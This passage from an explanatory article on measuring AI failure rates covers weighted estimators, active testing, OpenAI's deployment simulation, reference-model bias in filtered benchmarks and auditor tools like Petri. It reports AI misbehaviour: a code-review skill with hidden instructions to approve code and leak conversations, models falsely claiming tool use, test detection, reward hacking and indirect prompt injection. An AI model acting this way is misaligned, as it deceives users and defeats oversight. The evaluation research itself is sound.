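- A code review assistant contained hidden instructions to approve any code with a certain comment and to send out parts of its conversations.
- A tool for managing software packages, with 5,124 downloads, fetched scripts from the internet and contained deliberately obscured code.

These three cases show different kinds of harm a malicious skill can do. However, about half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying which version of another program they need. Even among the 87, a manual review found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. A reader who saw only the three cases might miss this and conclude that a quarter of all skills steal data. Liu and colleagues state that their cases are "not representative of the typical vulnerable skill" and describe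 how they chose them, so readers can distinguish the examples from the overall rate.

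## Estimating how often failures occur in real use

Testers can estimate how often a model fails its users by running it on a representative sample of real use and measuring the share of failures. They can also test some kinds of scenario more heavily than others and weight the results to correct for this. Pollsters do the same when they interview extra people in a small region and then give each of their answers less weight.

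### Dividing by the inclusion probability

To weight the results, testers need to know two things about each scenario: its inclusion probability, *π*(*s*), and its share of real use, *u*(*s*). The estimated failure rate in use is then

*R* = Σ *u*(*s*) × *y*(*s*) ÷ *π*(*s*)

where the sum runs over the tested scenarios, and *y*(*s*) is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it passed. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

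It works because the inclusion probability cancels out. Suppose the testers repeat the whole procedure many times. A scenario enters the test with probability *π*(*s*), the model then fails on it with probability *p*(*s*), and each failure adds *u*(*s*) ÷ *π*(*s*) to the estimate. On average, the scenario therefore contributes

*π*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*) ÷ *π*(*s*) = *u*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

The sum of these contributions over the whole pool is the failure rate in use.

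Suppose a tester can run model A 60 times and draws 15 scenarios of each type at random from the example pool. The table shows how much each failure counts.

| Type of scenario | Inclusion probability | Share of use per scenario | One failure adds | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 1.9% | 0.119% | 6.33 points | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 12.5% | 0.033% | 0.27 points | 1.5 |
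| Conflicting goals | 25% | 0.015% | 0.06 points | 7.5 |
| Misleading documents | 75% | 0.005% | 0.007 points | 3 |

Model A fails about 12 of the 60 runs on average, a raw failure rate of 20.3%. The weighted estimate averages 0.15 × 6.33 + 1.5 × 0.27 + 7.5 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.007, or 1.8%, which is the true failure rate in real use.

The estimate from a single test can still be far from the true rate. A has an 86% chance of passing all 15 routine requests, in which case the estimate averages only 0.9%. If A fails even one of them, the estimate is at least 6.3%.

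### Three ways to spend 60 runs

The standard error of a weighted estimate depends on how the tester divides the runs between the types. If a type makes up a share *W* of real use, the model fails on it with probability *p*, and the tester gives it *n* runs, then

standard error = √(Σ *W*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where the sum runs over the types. For a fixed total number of runs, the error is smallest when each type's runs are in proportion to *W* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), its share of use times the standard deviation of its results. For model A, routine requests should get about 85% of the runs. They rarely fail, but they make up so much of real use that uncertainty about them dominates the estimate.

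| Rule | Routine | Ambiguous | Conflicting | Misleading | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas, weighted | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 2.5 points |
| Random draw by use | 57 on average | 2.4 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.06 on average | 1.7 points |
| Best allocation, weighted | 50 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 points |

All three rules give an estimate of 1.8% on average, but equal quotas are the least precise because three quarters of their runs test scenarios that make up 5% of real use.

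None of these tests is precise enough to be useful, since each standard error is close to the failure rate or larger. To reduce the standard error to 0.2 points, the tester would need about 9,100 runs with equal quotas, 4,500 with a random draw and 3,100 with the best allocation. The best allocation needs about 30% fewer runs than a random draw, but it requires a rough idea of the failure probabilities, which the tester could get from a small pilot test.

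### When weighting fails

Weighting can't correct for scenarios that had no chance of selection. If the tester left out routine requests, the weighted estimate for model A would average 0.9%, however many runs the tester added. The exact condition, given in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is that every scenario that can occur in use and on which the model can fail must have some chance of selection. A rule that keeps only the 60 scenarios with the most failures breaks this condition, because scenarios below the cut-off have no chance of selection.

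For many tests, nobody knows the inclusion probabilities. No one can calculate the chance that a contributor to Palisade's bounty would think of a particular situation, or that someone would flag a particular bad conversation. The clearest case is the 54 scenarios on which model A failed once. Each scenario's inclusion probability is A's probability of failing on it, so to calculate the weights, the tester would already need to know the failure probabilities that the test is supposed to measure.

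The shares of use can also be wrong. If conflicting goals made up 3% of real use instead of 0.9%, and routine requests made up correspondingly less, A's true failure rate would be 2.8%. A tester who used the old shares would still report about 1.8%, and the standard error would not reflect the mistake.

### Active testing

If testers can predict where a model is likely to fail, they can test those scenarios more often and still get an unbiased estimate. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for cases where correct answers are expensive, for example because an expert has to supply each one.

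Their procedure uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict how large the tested model's error will be on each item in the pool. The tester draws an item at random, with higher probabilities for larger predicted errors, and obtains the correct answer. The surrogate can then learn from this answer before the next draw. To correct for the extra hard items, each error gets the weight

*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*) ÷ (*N* − *m*) × (1 ÷ ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

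Here *N* is the size of the pool, *M* is the number of items the tester will draw, *m* is the number of the current draw, and *q* is the probability of drawing this item on that draw. If all the remaining items are equally likely, the weight is 1. At the first of 60 draws from a pool of 1,000, an item with half the equal-chance probability gets a weight of about 1.9.

With a perfect surrogate, the probabilities would be exactly proportional to the true errors. Every error divided by its probability would then give the same number, so a single draw would be enough. Real surrogates are worse, but Kossen and colleagues needed only about a quarter as many answers as with random sampling on two simpler sets of images, and about half as many on a more complex set.

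A poor surrogate can make estimates less accurate than those from random sampling. This happened when Kossen and colleagues used one image classifier's uncertainty to predict its errors, probably because the classifier was confident about some of its mistakes. As a safeguard, they gave every item a minimum probability of selection, which stops any weight from becoming extreme.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation the method needs in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. They gave a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and used it as the surrogate without further training. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a target model ten times larger. On text classification tasks, active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 25–50% compared with random sampling.

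The method failed on a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, and Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to a large number of wrong labels. A likely explanation is that a good surrogate gives the same answer as the target model on a mislabelled sentence, and so predicts a small error. The procedure then rarely selects that sentence, but when it does, the apparent error is large and gets a large weight. Wrong labels can therefore distort the results of this method as well as those of tests made from failures.

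Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single test by repeatedly resampling its weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so testers should treat these intervals as somewhat too narrow. A newer method, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), combines the weighted sample with easily obtained predictions to reduce the error further.

Researchers disagree about how much such methods improve on random sampling. Ling and colleagues found that methods trained on earlier models' results did worse than random sampling when the new models differed from the earlier ones. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) reports that several non-random methods, including its own, reliably beat the average of a random sample, even for models outside the range of earlier ones. But its method switches to random selection when many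 questions have identical results across the earlier models, because there is then too little information to predict how the new model will do on each question.

All these methods estimate the average over a pool or a benchmark. That average equals the failure rate in real use only if the pool has the same mix of scenarios as real use or the tester weights the scenarios to match that mix.

### Concentrating on rare failures

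Random sampling takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs. They reduced this number with importance sampling, which samples likely failures more often and then reweights the results to match the original distribution.

The researchers started from school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were heavily concentrated in certain versions. In one problem about coloured golf balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one such case, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. To find these failures, a program started with random versions, recorded which names and numbers appeared in the failures,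 and drew those more often in the next round. It repeated this ten times. The researchers then mixed in some uniform draws so that every version could still be selected.

For one exceptional combination of problem and model, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. With the most concentrated failures Kim and colleagues tested for each model, the reduction was less than fivefold in nine of 17 combinations. They also counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out occasional slips that a user who gets a single answer could still encounter. The 156-fold reduction was measured with a vote over 16 answers, and it almost disappeared with four.

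Importance sampling also works on a model's answers to a fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted them to match the original model's probabilities. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method estimates how likely the model is to fail in one scenario, which is different from how often it fails in real use.

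Another approach estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. A tester keeps the prompts that gave the worst tenth of results, generates new prompts whose results are at least as bad, and keeps the worst tenth of those. The remaining prompts represent the worst 1% of the original distribution. If 30% of the prompts generated from these exceed the threshold for a severe failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used such a procedure to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

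Their prompts were sequences of text fragments selected by a mathematical rule. Every model was therefore tested on the same precisely defined distribution, but that distribution does not resemble what people type. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as rates in deployment. The mathematics problems have the same limitation. In both experiments, the researchers could calculate exact weights because they invented the distribution.

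### OpenAI's comparison of the two kinds of test

Such experiments lack real conversations, which OpenAI has. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's conversations to compare representative sampling with selection by vulnerability, and checked the forecasts against what models did after release. It is the most direct test so far of which kind of scenario better predicts failures in use.

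For the representative sample, they drew user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They cut each conversation off after that message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, invented facts and false claims about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of replies with each misbehaviour as the forecast. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to its real conversations.

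They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. It therefore represents a large part of ChatGPT traffic, but not all of it.

The comparison was with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. OpenAI uses results on these prompts in its system cards and release decisions. The prompts cover nine of the 20 behaviours, all of them types of disallowed content. Nobody knows how likely each prompt was to be included in the set, so Williams and colleagues could not weight the results. Instead, for each behaviour, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to the same models' rates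 in use, both on a logarithmic scale. They then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's rate in use. They also tried simply forecasting that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### Predicting whether a behaviour becomes more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The nine behaviours and three changes of model gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

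The percentages make the gap look larger than it is. Three of the six errors with Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Missing a change is a weakness of the prompts, but it is a different error from predicting the wrong direction. Without these three ties, the simulation got nine of ten predictions right and Challenging Prompts got seven.

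In the other 14 comparisons, where the changes were smaller, the simulation had no advantage: it was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. A developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change substantially, so they can't expect 92% accuracy from an arbitrary forecast. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

### Predicting the rate itself

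Williams and colleagues ran their strictest test of the exact-rate forecasts on GPT-5.4. They revised the simulation after the model's release but finalized its forecasts before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The table shows some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate after release | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
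| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | not covered | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | not covered | 11.0 |

The simulation was more accurate than Challenging Prompts for six of the nine behaviours that both covered. A statistical test of the average difference gave a *p*-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the researchers had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirming their hypothesis.

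Some of the simulation's advantage may also come from how the researchers converted the Challenging Prompts results into rates. They used a line through the results of three earlier models, which is a weak basis for a forecast. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, about 16 times too low. The directional comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't need a conversion.

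The simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. The rates of nine behaviours had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and for these the old rate was usually the better forecast. The simulation was better for eight of the other 11. It predicted the large increase in lying about tools almost exactly. Assuming that rates stay the same would miss any new problem of this kind.

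The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far developers can rely on the forecasts.

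### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own conversations. Since these conversations came from the right model, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared these replies with those GPT-5.4 wrote to the older model's conversations to isolate the effect of using old conversations.

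The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Choosing representative scenarios is therefore not enough for an accurate estimate. The model must also fail on each scenario as often in the test as it does in use, and no weighting of the scenarios can correct for a difference between the two rates.

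The same problem arises if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For several conventional evaluations, including coding tasks and mathematics problems, the share was 98.9–100%. Test detection doesn't explain the weaker results of Challenging Prompts, however, since those prompts also come from real conversations.

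Real use also changes over time. The typical variation in misbehaviour rates between weeks under the same model was larger than the typical difference between successive models. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, although they used a longer period themselves.

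A representative sample can also reveal failures that nobody has thought to look for. In a retrospective analysis, the researchers found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. Prompts built from older models' failures would not have been designed to catch it. This is one example, and a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the search would find rarer ones.

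### Forecasts from public conversations

Auditors outside OpenAI can't draw from its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation for each of three models with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

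WildChat can therefore help an auditor tell common failures from rare ones, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models. The forecasts may also be less accurate for other companies' models, since the WildChat conversations were with older OpenAI models and the researchers checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT traffic. They did not test whether public conversations can predict failures in agents, which depend much more on tools.

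### Harms too rare for a random sample

OpenAI states that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, but the failure would occur dozens of times across hundreds of millions of conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and then correct for the oversampling. They did not test this idea. It would combine the realism of actual conversations with the efficiency of importance sampling, but it would only work if testers could roughly predict which kinds of conversation produce the rare failures.

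Forecasts that extrapolate from less severe results depend on the test set in a similar way. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses a method that uses the highest failure scores in a test to predict failures across a much larger number of interactions. The method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer mistake, but it can predict too few if the test set lacks a rare kind of scenario on which the model often fails.

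Old conversations also lack situations that only a new model makes possible, such as the use of a new tool. Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests with deliberately difficult scenarios necessary, both for these situations and for very rare harms. OpenAI describes the simulation as "a complement to, not a replacement for, adversarial evaluations".

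## Comparing models on selected scenarios

Buyers and regulators often only need to know which of two models fails less often. A test can exaggerate both failure rates and still rank the models correctly, as long as it doesn't exaggerate one rate much more than the other. A test made from one model's failures usually exaggerates that model's failure rate much more than the other's.

### How the order depends on the reference model

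Take the 54 scenarios in the example pool that model A failed in a single run. On fresh runs, A fails about 32% of the time, because of regression to the mean. Model B's expected number of failures on the same scenarios is

8 × 2% + 12 × 10% + 30 × 20% + 4 × 60% = 9.76

or about 18%. A buyer who saw these results would conclude that B is much safer.

Suppose another tester selects the scenarios that B failed instead. In a single run on the whole pool, B fails 52 scenarios on average, 16 of them routine requests and 12 from each of the other three types. On fresh runs of these scenarios, B fails about 21% of the time and A about 19%.

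| Scenarios | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, counted equally | 5.4% | 5.2% | B, narrowly |
| The 54 that A failed | 32% | 18% | B |
| The 52 that B failed | 19% | 21% | A |

Each tester gave both models the same scenarios and reported only fresh runs, yet the testers disagree about which model is better. Fresh runs remove the lucky and unlucky results from the first round, but they don't change which scenarios are in the set.

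The general formula for failure rates explains the disagreement. In a test made from A's failures, each scenario's weight is A's failure probability, *p*(*A*, *s*). A's expected failure rate on fresh runs therefore contains the square of this probability, as before, but B's is

*R*(*B*) = Σ *p*(*A*, *s*) × *p*(*B*, *s*) ÷ Σ *p*(*A*, *s*)

A's weaknesses count twice, once in choosing the scenarios and once in scoring them, while B's count only once. If the two models have the same failure rate on the whole pool, A's disadvantage on its own set plus B's disadvantage on its own set equals

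Σ (*p*(*A*, *s*) − *p*(*B*, *s*))² ÷ Σ *p*(*A*, *s*)

When testers start from scenarios where one model failed, their choice of model affects the result unless all the models have the same failure probability on every scenario. The effect grows as the models' weaknesses differ more.

In the example, A's disadvantage on its own set is about 14 percentage points and B's is 3, because A's failures are more concentrated. More than half come from the 60 scenarios with conflicting goals.

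### AFLite and the penalty for the reference model

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough experiment on this effect. It tested 18 language models on four datasets. The models were from an earlier generation and tiny by today's standards, with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell how two sentences are logically related, for example whether the second follows from the first. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

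The researchers made each test harder with AFLite, an algorithm that removes examples a reference model finds easy. Their version works as follows:

1. Train the reference model on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn every example into an embedding.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the training examples, giving them only the embeddings and the correct labels.
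3. Have these classifiers predict the label of each test example, and calculate the share of predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the test examples for which this share reaches a threshold. Remove the most predictable training examples as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a round removes few training examples.

If a simple classifier can predict the right answer from the reference model's embedding, the example is probably easy for that model. These classifiers never train on the test examples. With most reference models, the first round removed more than half of the test examples.

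Phang and colleagues repeated this with each of the 18 models as the reference and scored all 18 on every filtered set. Stronger reference models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest reference model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The rankings changed with the reference model, even when the researchers ignored each model's results on its own filtered set. On MNLI and SNLI, strong reference models greatly distorted the order. On the two common-sense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

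Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of this instability: filtered tests may not be reliable for comparing models, or some instability is expected because filtering with a strong reference model leaves mostly examples that are hard for all models. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. If the second interpretation is right, the filtered tests are imprecise but not unfair, and more examples would make the ranking more stable.

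The second reading probably explains much of the results on MNLI and SNLI. It works less well for the common-sense datasets, where the ranking still varied even though most models scored far above chance. It also can't explain why the reference models fell in the rankings. When the researchers filtered a test with a model and then scored the same model on it, the model nearly always fell several places, except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Chance alone should have moved some reference models up, but none rose on any dataset.

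The filter also tended to keep examples on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and an example entered the dataset only if at least three of them agreed. When the reference model was stronger, annotators had agreed less on the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any case, the comparison between models depended most on the examples with the least certain answers.

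Examples that people wrote to fool a model showed a similar pattern. In two rounds of one such dataset, the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at about chance on those examples, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. This evidence is weaker because the writers of the human-written sets had targeted only two of the 18 models.

### Evidence from large language models

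No experiment on large language models matches this one, in which the researchers changed only the reference model. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports a related result for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The creators of TruthfulQA wrote questions, discarded those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and later wrote more questions without this filter. Models from the GPT-3 family do significantly better on the unfiltered questions. This would be expected if the filter penalized the reference model, but the unfiltered questions may also be easier for every model.

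OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, with its prompts aimed at earlier GPT models, is another likely case.

The most direct recent check looked for a bias in the opposite direction, in favour of the models used to select the scenarios. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) refused. Refusing is the desired response, so this rule should raise those families' scores. The researchers reasoned that a systematic bias would place all five families above three models that were not used in the selection. They concluded that the pattern of scores reflected differences in ability instead.

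This check is too weak to rule out the effect. A family that took part in the filtering might score below the outsiders because it is less safe, even if the filter raised its score. To separate the filter's effect from differences in safety, researchers would have to select the questions again with different models, as Phang and colleagues did. The rule also needed only two refusals out of five, which limits the influence of any one family.

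### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

Factors other than the choice of scenarios can also make a comparison unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful.

They call the first **conceptual coherence**. The two rates must estimate comparable quantities, which testers can check by writing down a probabilistic threat model for each. A common mistake is to count attempts differently. In one published comparison, one method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%, but the first figure drew on 392 responses per harmful request and the second on one. If each response has a 1% chance of counting as a success, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

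Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Readers often can't spot the mistake, because many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish.

The second condition is **measurement validity**: each rate must accurately measure the quantity it stands for. The prompts must actually be harmful, and the judge's mistakes must not favour one model, which can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from the paper, two models each comply with half of all harmful requests and the judge is right 80% of the time about each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

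A judge can report different rates of harmful responses for two models that both respond harmfully half the time, if its error rates differ between them. For example, if it recognises 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. If it recognises 90% of the second model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

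Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured a distortion of this kind between two prompts rather than two models. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. A follow-up prompt either asked the model to reconsider or expressed confidence in its knowledge. According to an automatic scorer, invented claims were 9.3 percentage points more common after the expression of confidence. When another language model labelled the same 300 matched pairs of responses, the difference was only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The scorer had agreed with that model on 92% of responses in a separate balanced sample, which showed little sign of this discrepancy. Neither method involved human raters, so the smaller figure may not be right.

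Selecting scenarios by vulnerability can make uneven judging worse. If a judge regularly misreads one model's way of refusing, the testers will select the scenarios where this happens and treat them as failures of that model. Fresh runs won't expose the problem, because the judge will misread the new refusals too.

### Auditors that invent the scenarios

Some tests have no fixed scenarios. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, gives an "auditor" model a short instruction, called a seed, about a situation to explore. The auditor writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of tools the tested model calls. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

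The auditor reacts to each answer, so two models that start from the same seed soon face different scenarios. It may find a productive line of questioning with one model and miss it with the other. The result reflects the auditor's success with each model as well as the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tests every model on the same 181 seeds with each of two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for a total of 362 conversations per model. Anthropic says the scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. But relative scores can also depend on the seeds, since a different mix could reverse the order of two models with different weaknesses.

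A reference model can also influence the seeds. Anthropic suggests that people writing new seeds test drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This helps them find out whether a seed can bring out any bad behaviour. It may also favour seeds that exploit those older models' weaknesses, although nobody has measured whether this affects the rankings.

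Changes that make the scenarios more realistic can also affect models unequally. When Anthropic made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious and placed them later in the conversation, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Some of these models had missed or ignored the opportunity, so their lower scores aren't evidence that they would behave well if they noticed it.

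*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a particular behaviour occurs. A model writes a set of scenarios from a description of the behaviour, and an auditor then acts them out. Repeated runs can produce different scenarios even with the same settings. The auditor stops early once it has brought out the behaviour, so conversations with different models can differ in length.

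The researchers checked how much their settings affect the ranking of four Claude models on self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every setting gives the same order. *W* equals 1 minus the measure of diversity that Zhang and Hardt use for benchmarks.

| What the researchers varied | Settings | Agreement (*W*) | Average *W* for random rankings |
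|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | 5 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Maximum length of the conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| The auditor's reasoning effort | 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Rankings agreed across levels of reasoning effort little more than random rankings would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked as the least biased model in nearly every setting, and most of the changes in rank were among the other three models. A large gap between models can therefore persist even when changes in the auditor reorder models with closer scores.

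The choice of auditor can change the results even when the scenario descriptions stay the same. Gupta and colleagues gave four auditors the same descriptions and asked them to tell ordinary models from versions with a deliberately added quirk. For a quirk that made the model more and more upbeat, GPT-5 as auditor found a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale, while the others found about six.

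### What the auditor has read

An auditor's background material can also change the result. In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours, including reward hacking, which in their audits meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks.

One group of auditors got no extra material. A second group could look at the code of a real software project, which earlier research had found makes audits more realistic. A third group got records of the tested model's performance on a related benchmark, along with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The table shows average reward hacking scores from 1 to 10, where higher means more reward hacking. Nearly every average covers 20 audits.

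| Auditor | Extra material | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Software project | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark records | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | Software project | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | Benchmark records | 7.0 | 9.1 |

The tested models are the same in every row, but Grok 4.5's score ranges from 1.3 to 9.1, and how it compares with DeepSeek also changes. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor and had the benchmark records, the tested Grok 4.5 did clearly worse than DeepSeek. With the software project, the tested Grok 4.5 did slightly better, though that difference could be chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, the two were level.

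In a follow-up experiment, the auditors got only the abstract and most of the increase remained, so the benchmark records themselves mattered less than they had seemed to. The abstract probably helped the auditors invent scenarios that invite the behaviour, because it describes what the benchmark tests. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking, but a collection of real software projects still lowered the scores for three of the four pairs of auditor and tested model.

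Slater and colleagues don't know why the software project lowered the scores. It may have tied the auditor to a situation that offers little temptation, in which case the audit misses failures. The tested models may also cheat less when a task looks real, which would mean the audit is closer to real use. The extra material had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, so these results don't show that all audits are this sensitive.

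A model may also have an advantage on a test it wrote itself. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) studied translation tests in which a model both wrote the source texts and scored the translations. The bias towards the model's own translations was strongest when the source texts closely resembled one another. Choosing dissimilar texts reduced the bias significantly for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT.

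### Scenarios from public contests

Public red-teaming contests, in which volunteers compete to make models misbehave, produce large collections of failures that reflect which models the participants attacked and how hard they tried. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that effort was uneven across the 13 models in their contest and that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. To build a benchmark, they kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so easier targets could contribute more attacks, and a model that nobody defeated in a scenario contributed none for it. A model released after the contest has a further advantage because participants developed the attacks against other models.

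### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use several reference models. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, screened 2,200 generated questions with four models from different companies. It kept 1,013 questions that at most two of the models answered correctly, and people then reviewed them. No model answered 147 of the 1,013 correctly, so requiring all four to fail would have left a much smaller test.

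Using several reference models requires more runs and doesn't restore the pool's mix of scenarios. If testers run both A and B once on the example pool and keep every scenario that either of them failed, they get about 96 scenarios. On fresh runs of these, A fails 24% of the time and B 19%. The gap is smaller than on the scenarios A failed, but the two models are nearly level on the whole pool. A still looks clearly worse here because the rule discards most routine requests, where B is the weaker model. Phang and colleagues add that combining reference models would not stop AFLite from favouring examples with disputed labels, since it did so with every strong reference model.

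Testers can also leave the reference models out of the comparison. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests factual accuracy, picked difficult questions using models with public weights, to keep the selection separate from the proprietary models it evaluates. The paper describes this as ensuring "unbiased filtering", but the filtering is unbiased only if none of the evaluated models shares the reference models' weaknesses. Suppose a model C has the same failure probabilities as A. A test made from C's failures would then give failure rates of 32% for A and 18% for B, even though A was not used in the selection. In Phang and colleagues' experiment, too, the models that lost places had been trained on the task separately from the reference models and shared only a base model with them.

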